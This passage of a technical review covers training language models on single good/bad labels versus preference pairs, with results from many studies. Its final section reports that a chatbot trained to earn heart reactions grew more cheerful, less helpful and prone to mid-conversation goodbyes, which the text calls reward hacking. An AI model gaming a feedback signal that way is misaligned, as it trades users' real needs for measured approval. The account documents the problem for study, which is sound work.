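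The scores are pass@k percentages, where pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 shows whether the model can still find a solution in 256 attempts.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 | AMC23, pass@1 | AMC23, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
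| Correct only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Incorrect only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| GRPO (both) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |

Training on incorrect answers alone brought MATH accuracy to within a point of GRPO without lowering pass@256. Training on correct answers alone gave similar accuracy but lowered pass@256 by 5.7 points, because the model concentrated on fewer solutions. The differences on AIME 2025 are less certain because it has only 30 problems, and the gain from 46.7% to 53.3% is a difference of two problems.

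Zhu and colleagues then trained on both correct and incorrect answers, with a reward of +0.1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. On MATH, this version scored 76.6% at pass@1 and 96.7% at pass@256. In this experiment, weighting incorrect answers ten times as heavily as correct ones did not hurt performance.

A second model, Qwen3-4B, can answer with or without a long reasoning phase, and Zhu and colleagues trained it in the mode without one. Training on incorrect answers alone raised its MATH accuracy to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it already achieved with the reasoning phase. Training on correct answers alone did not improve its accuracy. The model clearly had the ability before training, and penalising its mistakes was enough to make it use that ability without the reasoning phase.

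### Why fresh samples make a difference

Zhu and colleagues explain their results by looking at how one training step changes the logits. If an incorrect answer contains a token with probability p, and another token v has probability p_v, the changes are proportional to

$$\Delta z_{\text{penalised}} = -\,p(1-p), \qquad \Delta z_v = +\,p\,p_v$$

The probabilities of nearly certain tokens, such as those required by grammar, hardly change, because p(1 − p) is 0.0099 at p = 0.99 but 0.25 at p = 0.5. Training on a problem also stops automatically once the policy no longer makes mistakes on it.

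The other tokens gain probability through the same redistribution that made A more dominant when training penalised C. Zhu and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a strong model's most probable alternatives are often right.

Sampling fresh responses from the policy multiplies the average push on a token by its probability p, which is small for rare tokens. When training lowers log-probabilities, a token with p = 0.01 gets a push of 0.99 each time it appears, but it appears in only 1% of the policy's own samples, so the average push is 0.0099. A fixed dataset contains the token just as often even after the policy has almost stopped producing it, so the full push continues.

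On-policy training also makes the two labels more alike than the results suggest. Correct and incorrect answers together have a probability of 1, so

$$\sum_{y\ \text{incorrect}} \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;=\; 1 - \sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Lowering the total probability of incorrect answers is the same as raising the total probability of correct ones, so with unlimited fresh samples, the two objectives in Zhu and colleagues' experiment would produce identical updates. In practice, each update uses only eight answers per problem, and several updates reuse the same batch. Training on correct answers then probably favours the solutions that happened to be sampled, which would explain the loss of variety.

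### When good answers are rare

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on tasks that the models could hardly do at first. They used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and their standard method was DAPO, a variant of GRPO. SynLogic is a collection of logic puzzles, and Operation is a set of problems with newly defined mathematical operations. The table gives accuracy in percent.

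| Model and task | Before training | Both labels | Incorrect only | Correct only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 68.7 | 70.3 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 1.5 | 24.8 |
| Llama, MATH500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 36.9 | 35.7 |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 67.2 | 69.2 |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 13.0 |

Training on incorrect answers worked almost as well as training on correct ones in mathematics, but it didn't help on the logic puzzles. Wu and colleagues conclude that it works only where the model already has a high pass@k. This fits the redistribution rule, because when a correct answer has little probability, penalising one wrong answer mostly raises the probability of other wrong answers. Training on a single correct answer raises that answer's probability directly.

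Their classification does not fit every result. They counted Llama as weak in mathematics, yet training on incorrect answers alone raised its MATH500 score by 4.4 points, slightly more than training on correct answers did. Whether incorrect answers alone help may depend on how often the model succeeds.

The method also gives each incorrect answer little weight on hard tasks. DAPO weights answers as GRPO does, so if one of eight answers is correct, that answer gets a weight of +2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38. Wu and colleagues describe the undesired-only version as DAPO with the correct answers masked out, which suggests that the wrong answers kept these small weights. By the identity above, the average effect of the undesired-only update would then be one seventh that of the desired-only update. The objective in Zhu and colleagues' paper instead gives every wrong answer a weight of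 −1. The small weights may therefore explain part of the failure on SynLogic.

Qwen's MATH500 score also rose from 40.8% to 57.5% when Wu and colleagues assigned rewards at random, and to 57.0% when they rewarded incorrect answers. This weakens the evidence from mathematics, because random rewards produced about 60% of the improvement from undesired responses alone, without any information about which answers were correct. Qwen may also have seen some test problems before. Given the first 60% of a MATH500 problem, it reproduced the rest exactly in 21% of cases. Memorisation cannot be the whole explanation, because random rewards also helped on Operation problems, where Wu and colleagues found no sign of leakage.

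The evidence still comes mostly from one family of models. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also compares training on correct and incorrect answers separately, but all three models it tests are Qwen models, one of which was trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

### Responses from an older policy

Generating fresh responses for every update is slow, so developers often train on responses from an older version of the policy. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, studied how much weight undesired responses can bear in this case. Their method, AsymRE, maximises

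$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[(r(y) - V)\,\log \pi_\theta(y)\right]$$

where μ is the older policy, r the reward and V a baseline chosen by the developer. With rewards of 1 for good responses and 0 for bad ones, V = 0 means supervised finetuning on desired responses and V = 1 means training on undesired ones only. In on-policy training, V has no effect on the average update. In off-policy training, it determines where the policy ends up.

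Arnal and colleagues prove this for a policy with a separate logit for each response. If V is below the older policy's average reward, the trained policy keeps a range of responses, and its average reward is at least as high as the older policy's. If V equals or exceeds that average, the trained policy usually shrinks to a single response. Training on undesired responses alone sets V = 1, which is above the average unless the older policy never makes a mistake.

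This result also explains the threshold in PMPO. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows that lowering V is equivalent to adding a term that imitates the older model's responses, and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) interprets it the same way. PMPO's KL penalty is such a term. Both methods are stable in theory if the weights, averaged over the older model's responses, are positive. For PMPO trained only on undesired responses, that average is β − 1, so β must be above 1, as Abdolmaleki and colleagues found in experiments.

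Arnal and colleagues tested the prediction on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with problems from MATH. Correct answers had a reward of +1 and incorrect ones −1, and the policy that generated the answers was updated every 250 steps. The baseline was the average reward for each problem plus a shift δ. All seven runs with δ = 0 collapsed, while the seven with δ = −0.1 stayed stable. For a problem with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, that shift changes the weights only slightly, from +1 to +1.1 for correct answers and from −1 to −0.9 for incorrect ones.

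Larger positive values of the shift δ made training collapse sooner. When δ was negative, however, accuracy tended to improve as δ approached zero, so undesired responses remained useful as long as their total weight was not too large. Results on a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters supported this conclusion.

In a separate off-policy comparison, *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) found that AsymRE averaged 48.4% over seven mathematics tests and GRPO averaged 46.4%. The advantage is modest, since AsymRE did better on four tests and worse on three, including the two AIME competitions.

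Equal weights may not keep the two labels balanced throughout training either. *ASymPO* (2026) measures each response's contribution to the loss as its weight multiplied by its average negative log-probability per token. If this average is 0.2 nats for a correct answer with weight +1 and 0.6 nats for an incorrect answer with weight −1, the incorrect answer contributes three times as much. Standard methods limit this imbalance by comparing the current policy's probabilities with those of the policy that generated the responses, but some asynchronous systems do not have the older probabilities.

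*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* reports stable training on good and bad examples without a KL penalty, even on fixed data. It uses a form of importance sampling, which multiplies each response's weight by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older policy. An undesired response therefore loses influence as the current policy becomes less likely to produce it, much as it does in Negative Preference Optimization.

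### Which undesired responses help

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment*, found that unlearning some undesired responses makes a model worse. They estimate the change in expected reward, J, from unlearning one response with weight ω as

$$\Delta J \approx -\frac{\omega}{2}\; \nabla_\theta J \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_U)$$

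If the dot product is positive, making the response more likely would raise the expected reward, so unlearning the response does harm. This can happen when a bad response shares useful features with good ones. Feng and colleagues unlearned random groups of 32 undesired responses from Llama 2. Unlearning some groups improved alignment, unlearning others worsened it, and the size of the change varied widely.

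The U2A method therefore gives each undesired response a weight, and many of the weights are zero. It adds a penalty equal to the sum of the square roots of the weights. Putting all the weight on one response gives a penalty of 1, while spreading it evenly over four gives 2, so the penalty favours a small selection. But U2A has to estimate the expected reward to make this selection. In the standard procedure, that requires a reward model trained on preference pairs, so the bad labels alone are not enough.

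*ResRL* (2026) makes a related objection to training on incorrect mathematical answers. A wrong solution often shares most of its steps with a correct one, so penalising it can make those valid steps less likely. The rule p(1 − p) protects shared tokens that are almost certain, but not those with moderate probability. ResRL again requires some desired responses, because it removes the part of the undesired response's internal representation that overlaps with theirs and penalises only the rest. For example, if the undesired response's representation were (3, 4) and the desired ones all lay along the first axis, only (0, 4) would remain.

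Plausible mistakes may be the most useful. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to write wrong solutions with convincing reasoning. It cites a 2025 study by Hamdan and Yuret in which near misses gave a much stronger learning signal than random wrong answers. The policy is also more likely to produce a near miss, so plausibility and on-policy sampling may help for the same reason, and these studies do not separate their effects.

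### Verified errors and opinions

In the mathematics experiments where training on undesired responses alone worked, a program labeled each response by comparing its final answer with a known solution. A person may label an answer bad because it is false, too long or merely not to their taste. By the same mechanism, mistaken labels would probably be harmful in on-policy training, because the responses the model gives most often also appear most often in the data. If some of those are good answers labeled bad, training repeatedly makes them less likely.

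In an experiment by Razin and colleagues that also used on-policy responses, DPO moved probability away from acceptable refusals in this way. The experiment used preference pairs, so it supports the inference only indirectly.

Verified labels do not seem strictly necessary. Gemma 2B learned from undesired responses alone when a reward model had merely ranked them in the lower half, as long as the KL penalty was strong enough. But the same reward model also measured Gemma's progress in these runs, so the result does not show that people would have preferred the new answers.

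None of these studies changed only the source of the labels while keeping the model, prompts and penalty the same. Guo and colleagues' collapsed run used off-policy responses and human preferences on Pythia-6.9B, while Zhu and colleagues' successful runs used fresh responses and verified answers on models that were already good at mathematics. Training on undesired responses can therefore be harmful in one setting and highly effective in another, but we can't tell from these results how much of the difference comes from verification.

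## How much a single label is worth

Data efficiency can mean how well a policy performs for a given number of labels, generated responses, or minutes of annotation. Binary feedback can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

Suppose an annotator needs 60 seconds to read an answer and 5 seconds to decide. An hour of work then produces about 55 single labels or 29 preference pairs. The annotator reads almost the same number of answers either way (55 and 58). A user who was going to read the answer anyway needs only 5 extra seconds to label it.

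When researchers compare KTO with DPO by splitting n preference pairs into 2n labelled responses, both methods train on the same responses, so the result measures only performance per response. KTO gets twice as many labels, but they are derived from the comparisons, so the experiment cannot show how long it would take to judge each response separately or whether those judgments would agree with the comparisons.

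### Training on one response per prompt

Ethayarajh and colleagues also trained KTO on only one labelled response per prompt, again using Zephyr-SFT. This halved the UltraFeedback data, leaving KTO with one labelled response for every pair of responses DPO had.

| Test | Starting model | DPO, all pairs | KTO, all responses | KTO, one per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
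| BBH | 46.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 |
| MMLU | 57.2 | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 |
| HumanEval | 30.1 | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.7 |

With half the data, KTO kept about three quarters of its gain on GSM8K and more than half of its gain on BBH. It still scored well above DPO on both, although DPO was unusually weak in this experiment.

The second test extended the earlier comparison on Mistral-7B and OpenAssistant, with GPT-4 as the judge. Many OpenAssistant prompts have several answers, so keeping one per prompt removed 72% of the training data.

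| Training | Win rate (90% interval) |
|---|---|
| None | 52.5% ± 3.7 |
| DPO | 60.0% ± 3.7 |
| KTO, all responses | 65.2% ± 3.6 |
| KTO, one per prompt | 63.1% ± 3.6 |

KTO leads DPO by 3.1 points on the reduced data. If the two sets of judgments are independent, the 90% interval for that difference runs from about −2 to +8 points. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that KTO did better with less data, but it makes a large disadvantage for KTO unlikely.

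Neither test includes a DPO model trained on fewer pairs. If DPO also performed nearly as well without most of its data, these datasets probably contain more examples than the models need. That could also explain why KTO did well without 90% of the desired responses. The labels also came from preference data, so a response labeled "good" may only have been the better of two bad ones.

### What a comparison adds

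Suppose an easy prompt has two answers of quality 8 and 7 out of 10, and a hard prompt has two answers of quality 3 and 2. A user gives a thumbs-up to anything above 5.

| Prompt | Quality of the answers | Single labels | Preference pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 and 7 | good, good | 8 is better than 7 |
| Hard | 3 and 2 | bad, bad | 3 is better than 2 |

The single labels separate the easy prompt from the hard one, which is of little use to a policy that has to answer both. They don't show which of the two answers to a prompt is better, so KTO would push the answers scored 8 and 7 up alike, and those scored 3 and 2 down alike. The pairs rank the answers to each prompt but don't show whether either answer is good. DPO treats "3 is better than 2" exactly like "8 is better than 7", so it raises the implied reward of the 3 relative to the 2 although both answers are bad.

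Ties are common even on a finer scale than thumbs up or down. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated two responses on a five-point scale and then chose between them. They still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. They could also mark both responses as too bad to compare, an option that ordinary preference pairs lack. The researchers excluded those judgments from the preference data.

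Neither a single label nor an ordinary preference pair records how large the difference in quality is. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, add this to DPO by replacing the certain label "A is better" with a probability

$$p = \sigma(\gamma m)$$

where m is the difference between the two responses' scores and γ is a constant. With γ = 0.5, a one-point difference gives a target of 0.62 and an eight-point difference gives 0.98. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model on Reddit preferences, using votes as scores. Its rating on MT-Bench rose from 6.84 to 7.23, whereas ordinary DPO lowered it to 6.49. The improvement over DPO on UltraFeedback was much smaller (7.53 compared with 7.40). For KTO, they suggest weighting each response by how desirable it is, which requires a score as well as a label.

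Comparing answers to different prompts could provide some of the information that same-prompt pairs leave out, such as the fact that the 8 is better than the 3. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), reward models trained on such comparisons outperformed those trained on same-prompt pairs, especially when the same-prompt responses were very similar. Reward models trained as classifiers also generally did better than Bradley-Terry models. The experiments used an existing reward model to measure quality, so they don't show how well people can compare answers to unrelated questions.

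### The information in good and bad labels

A label carries more information when it is less expected. If a label has probability p, it carries −log₂ p bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin flip.

Suppose a question has ten equally likely answers and exactly one is correct. A "right" label on one of them identifies the correct answer and provides log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, of information. A "wrong" label provides log₂(10/9), or 0.15 bits, and only raises the chance of each remaining answer from 10% to 11%. Further "wrong" labels on different answers provide more information each time, because each rules out a larger share of the remaining answers. The ninth eliminates one of the last two answers and provides a full bit, which brings the total for all nine to 3.3 bits.

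If nine of the ten answers are acceptable and one is bad, the values reverse, so the bad label carries 3.3 bits and a good label 0.15.

| Share of good responses | Bits in a good label | Bits in a bad label | Average per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.32 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 2.32 | 0.72 |
| 95% | 0.07 | 4.32 | 0.29 |

A comparison also carries at most one bit on average, when either response is equally likely to win. Once a policy gives good answers 95% of the time, a close comparison therefore carries more information than three good/bad labels do on average. Errors reduce these figures, so a label that is equally likely to be good or bad carries only 0.28 bits if it is wrong 20% of the time.

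The calculation fits the earlier results on mathematics and logic puzzles. Qwen2.5-Math-7B began with 63.2% accuracy on MATH so, if all problems are treated as equally hard, a "wrong" label carried about 1.4 bits and a "right" label about 0.7. Training on incorrect answers alone worked well for this model. Qwen2.5-7B began with 1.5% accuracy on the SynLogic puzzles, so a "right" label carried about 6 bits and a "wrong" label about 0.02. Training on incorrect answers alone did not help on these puzzles.

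The number of bits in a label measures how far it narrows the possibilities, not how much training on it improves a policy. On an open-ended prompt, even a very surprising bad label, which carries many bits, doesn't identify the best replacement response.

### Which half of a preference pair matters

Preference data allow a more direct test because a researcher can improve one response in a pair and leave the other unchanged. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to sort five answers per prompt into tiers from best to worst. They then took an 8-billion-parameter Llama model already finetuned in the open Tülu 3 project and trained it on different pairings of these tiers. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates after training on UltraFeedback. The model scored 12.7 before this training.

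| Tier of the response that varies | Desired response varies, undesired is worst | Undesired response varies, desired is best |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 36.5 | – |
| High | 30.9 | 33.6 |
| Medium | 26.7 | 34.2 |
| Low | 25.8 | 34.5 |
| Worst | – | 36.5 |

Changing the desired response made the score vary by 10.7 points, and changing the undesired one made it vary by 2.9. On OpenAssistant 2, the score varied by 5.7 and 1.7 points, respectively.

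Improving the desired response also widens the gap between it and the undesired one, so Pan and colleagues tested the two effects separately. When they improved both responses and held the gap roughly constant, the score rose by 7.1 to 8.7 points. When they kept the desired responses and widened the gap by making the undesired ones worse, it rose by 0.8 to 1.4 points. The changes in quality differed in size, but per unit of the reward model's score, better responses still raised the score by 2.3 to 4.0 points and a wider gap by only 0.3 to 0.9.

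Their explanation starts from the policy that minimises the DPO loss. If the desired and undesired responses are drawn independently, this policy is the same as BCO's ideal optimum. That optimum multiplies each response's reference probability by R^(1/β) and then normalises, where R is the response's frequency among desired responses divided by its frequency among undesired ones.

Suppose gibberish makes up 0.1% of desired responses and 10% of undesired ones. Its ratio of desired to undesired is 1/100, so the policy will almost never produce it. If gibberish rises to 50% of undesired responses and the other responses shrink in proportion, their ratios all grow by the same factor, which cancels when the policy is normalized. The policy barely changes, because it was already avoiding gibberish.

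BCO reaches this optimum from single labels. So if the two responses in each pair are drawn independently, knowing which responses were paired adds nothing with unlimited data. In real data, the two responses are often not independent. In the earlier 60–40 disagreement, for example, every comparison was between the same two answers, and DPO and BCO had different optima.

Pan and colleagues also tested an online version of DPO that kept the best responses as the desired ones but used the policy's own samples as the undesired ones. The gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over a policy's own samples, so the downward pushes cancel if they all have the same weight. For small β, this version of DPO is then approximately supervised finetuning on the desired responses plus a KL penalty. The results matched this prediction closely, with online DPO scoring 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and supervised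 finetuning 35.8 on UltraFeedback data.

This version of DPO labels every sample from the policy undesired, whatever its quality, so the policy cannot learn from the bad labels which of its answers are bad. Ordinary DPO with the best and worst responses scored 77.4 on IFEval and 62.2 on TruthfulQA, compared with 74.1 and 57.1 for finetuning, but it was barely better on AlpacaEval 2 (36.5 compared with 35.8). Undesired responses may therefore be more useful for following exact instructions and avoiding false statements than for general conversation. Their source also matters, since mixing in 10% on-policy data raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5 to 39.4 when the desired responses were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were poor.

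### Learning from the better of two weak answers

Training on a pair of answers of quality 3 and 2, with the 3 labeled as better, can still improve a model that already produces answers of quality 5. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) removed every UltraFeedback response generated by a model about as good as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or better, then trained two Llama models on the rest. The figures are averages over eight benchmarks.

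| Model | Before training | Finetuning on the better response | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

Imitating the better response made both models worse, but learning the difference between the two responses made them slightly better. A strict annotator labelling the responses one at a time might have marked both bad, and the data would then not have shown which was better.

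A simpler experiment shows both the strength and the danger of this signal. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. Finetuning on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs where the preferred response had three headings and the other had two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word a heading, because the pairs rewarded having more headings without indicating how many were enough.

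Geng and colleagues then built preference pairs without annotators. They paired answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one and always labelled the larger model's answer as better. DPO on these pairs performed as well across 11 benchmarks as DPO on the original Tülu 3 preference data. For the original data, GPT-4o had scored answers to 271,000 prompts at a cost of about $10,000, or roughly 4 cents per prompt.

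One group concludes that the quality gap between the two responses matters most, once the desired response is not much worse than what the starting model can produce. Pan and colleagues conclude that the desired response's quality matters most, although both groups trained the same finetuned Tülu 3 model. The two groups' results conflict less than their conclusions. Pan and colleagues doubled the AlpacaEval 2 score, from 12.7 to 25.8, even with pairs in which both responses were weak ("low" and "worst"). Better desired responses raised the score further.

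### Reliability and speed of single judgments

A widespread reason for preferring comparisons is that people find them easier and make fewer mistakes. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this in seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 100 people per task. One group gave each item a number, and the other saw the items in pairs and chose the one with the larger number. The researchers converted the scores into comparisons to measure errors in the same way. Four of the tasks show the range of results:

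| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Rating search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Estimating ages from photos | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Estimating distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |

Comparing items in pairs was faster and more accurate than scoring them one at a time in all seven tasks. But the largest differences came from tasks that required a numerical estimate, which a thumbs-up does not. In the two rating tasks, which most closely resemble feedback on answers, the two methods had similar errors, measured as disagreement between people. The times are for the whole task. If each item appeared in only one pair, the comparing group gave half as many answers as the scoring group, and scoring took less time per answer in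 both rating tasks.

The 2018 translation study by Kreutzer and colleagues found no clear advantage for ratings or comparisons. Raters were somewhat more consistent with their own earlier judgments when comparing translations than when rating them (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51 versus 0.40), but the difference was not statistically significant. Adjusting for each rater's habits raised agreement between raters from 0.23 to 0.28. Keeping only the most self-consistent raters raised it to 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for comparisons. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) cites these filtered figures and criticises other researchers for adopting pairwise preferences for summarisation without evaluating their reliability.

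The ratings were also more useful for training. A reward model trained on ratings raised the BLEU score by 1.1 points, while one trained on comparisons raised it by 0.8. But a five-point rating carries more information than a thumbs-up, and correcting for a harsh rater is easier on a finer scale.

Language models may annotate better by comparing texts than by scoring them one at a time. In *QuRating* (2024), GPT-3.5-turbo's comparisons of writing style matched a human ranking more closely than its scores from 1 to 10 did (Kendall's tau of 0.79 versus 0.61, where 1 is a perfect match). However, GPT-3.5-turbo is now an old model, and the test used 45 comparisons, one for each pair of ten documents, but only ten scores. Comparisons therefore did better per document, but not necessarily per judgment.

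The most closely matched data come from HelpSteer2, where the same annotators rated and compared the same responses. Wang and colleagues trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on each kind of label and tested how often they ranked the better of two responses higher. The model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0%, and the one trained on comparisons scored 91.5%, or 92.7% when its loss also used the strength of each preference. Training the ratings model further on comparisons gave 93.7%, so the two kinds of label seem to contain partly different information. But unlike a user giving a thumbs-up, the annotators saw both responses before rating either.

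### How many judgments each format needs

Shah and colleagues also analysed how many judgments people must give to estimate the quality of d items. They assume that judgments contain random Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ_c for scores and σ_o for comparisons. With n evenly distributed judgments, the average squared error per item under the best method is

$$\text{scores: } \frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}, \qquad \text{comparisons: between } 0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n} \text{ and } \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}$$

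where κ depends on the range of qualities relative to the noise and is at most 0.25. Doubling the number of judgments halves the error for scores, and the bounds for comparisons shrink at the same rate. Neither format becomes better merely because the dataset is large. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) reaches the same conclusion: the choice depends on the noise and the range of qualities, not on the number of judgments or items. The bounds are too loose to give a conversion rate, since the upper one is at least 400,000 times the lower.

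The theorem covers numerical scores, not binary feedback. A thumbs-up contains less, and how much less depends on how close the response is to the user's standard. Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity. If a user turns a noisy impression into a good or bad label, the label's Fisher information, as a share of what the numerical score would have provided, is

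$$\frac{\varphi(a)^2}{\Phi(a)\,\bigl(1-\Phi(a)\bigr)}$$

where a is the distance between the response's quality and the standard, in standard deviations of the noise, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the normal distribution. The share is 64% for a response exactly at the standard, 13% at two standard deviations and 1.5% at three.

In the easy prompt, with a standard of 5 and noise of one point, the label on the 7 provides 13% as much information as a score would, and the label on the 8 provides 1.5%. For a comparison, a is the difference between the two responses. If the comparison is equally noisy, "8 is better than 7" provides 44% as much information as measuring that difference directly. A single label is therefore most informative when the response is close to the standard, and a comparison is most informative when the two responses are similar in quality. When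 nearly every answer gets a thumbs-up, asking annotators to apply a stricter standard would make each label more informative without giving them more answers to read.

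## What happens when the labels come from real users

The case for binary feedback depends on users giving plenty of it. Contextual AI, which announced KTO in December 2023, argued that single labels are abundant because every company can mark its customer interactions as desired or undesired, for instance by whether a sale followed. Deployed products do produce many labels, but users give them selectively, and training on them can make a model more agreeable without improving its answers.

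### Meta's Love Reactions

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model for the Meta AI chatbot on a heart emoji that users can attach to a message. They chose this "Love Reaction" partly because it predicted whether new users would still be active in their second week. When the share of a user's first-day messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. These are correlations, and people who already like a chatbot may both click more hearts and come back more often.

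Users give a heart to only about 0.1% of messages. Han and colleagues used 100,000 messages with hearts, and collecting that many at this rate takes about 100 million messages. A product with 10,000 messages a day would need about 27 years.

The other 900,000 training examples had no heart, and Han and colleagues labelled them 0. A response with this label could still be good. Suppose 60% of responses are good and users give a heart to one good response in 600. Then 0.1% of all responses get a heart, and about 60% of those labelled 0 are good. Using the responses labelled 0 as undesired examples in KTO would lower the probability of many good responses.

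Han and colleagues instead trained a classifier, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, to predict the probability of a heart. A classifier can learn to rank responses correctly from such labels if users give hearts to the same fraction of good responses of every kind. If they give more hearts to farewells than to equally good explanations, the classifier learns to prefer farewells.

The classifier's average score predicted the change in hearts in live tests well, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten versions of the chatbot. Han and colleagues then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with three reward models, one each for helpfulness, safety and hearts. The model generated four responses to each prompt, and training used the one with the highest score. The team varied only the weight on hearts and tested each version on at least a million prompts from users.

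| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million prompts | Helpfulness score | Unsafe answers in safety tests | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The larger weight raised the number of hearts by 28%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 37%. For the smaller weight, the interval is about 1% to 19%. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user may send many of them.

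Most of the improvement seems to have come from tone. Responses became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The classifier was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so it is unlikely to have made the model more accurate. It also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, and filtering the training data barely reduced this problem.

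The version with the larger weight sometimes said goodbye in the middle of a conversation, and did so repeatedly if the user's message was unclear. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart, probably because people often use hearts to end a pleasant conversation. Training credited the last message for a label that reflected the whole conversation. The goodbyes are an example of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward is meant to encourage.

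A separate test suggests that the lack of pairs was not the main problem. Han and colleagues kept one response from each preference pair in a public dataset and trained a reward model on the resulting single labels. It ranked responses about 3% less accurately than a model trained on the pairs, and the gap was marginal with more than 100,000 examples. But those labels came from people who had compared two responses, so they didn't have the selection problems that hearts have.

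### Feedback mined from conversations

Users also show whether they are satisfied with a response by what they type next. For example, "Great job!" can be used to label the previous response good, and "That's wrong" to label it bad. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) describes a method that extracted more than 170,000 pieces of this feedback from chat logs, and reports that training on it helped.

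Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found feedback from real users much less reliable. They studied the public collections LMSYS, where people mainly test chatbots, and WildChat, where people use them for everyday tasks. In the 108 conversations they annotated in full, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback. Most of it was negative, such as rephrased requests, corrections and requests for missing detail.

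Automatic labelling adds its own errors. When GPT-4o-mini searched these conversations for feedback, 39% of the messages it flagged contained none, and it missed 64% of all the messages that did contain feedback. The human annotators agreed with each other fairly well, with a kappa of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Even a correctly detected good label could reward the wrong behaviour. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones, and many of those in LMSYS came from users who tried to get around the model's safety training and praised the model when it complied.

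Liu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models with KTO on the mined labels. They also tried supervised finetuning on new answers from GPT-4o-mini. Some answers were to randomly chosen prompts, some were to prompts whose original response had drawn a complaint, and some also took the complaint into account. MT-Bench contains short test questions, while WildBench contains longer and harder requests from real users. The finetuning rows use WildChat.

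| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO, LMSYS labels | 6.09 | 3.88 | 21.3 | −18.8 |
| KTO, WildChat labels | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers, random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers, prompts with complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers that use the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

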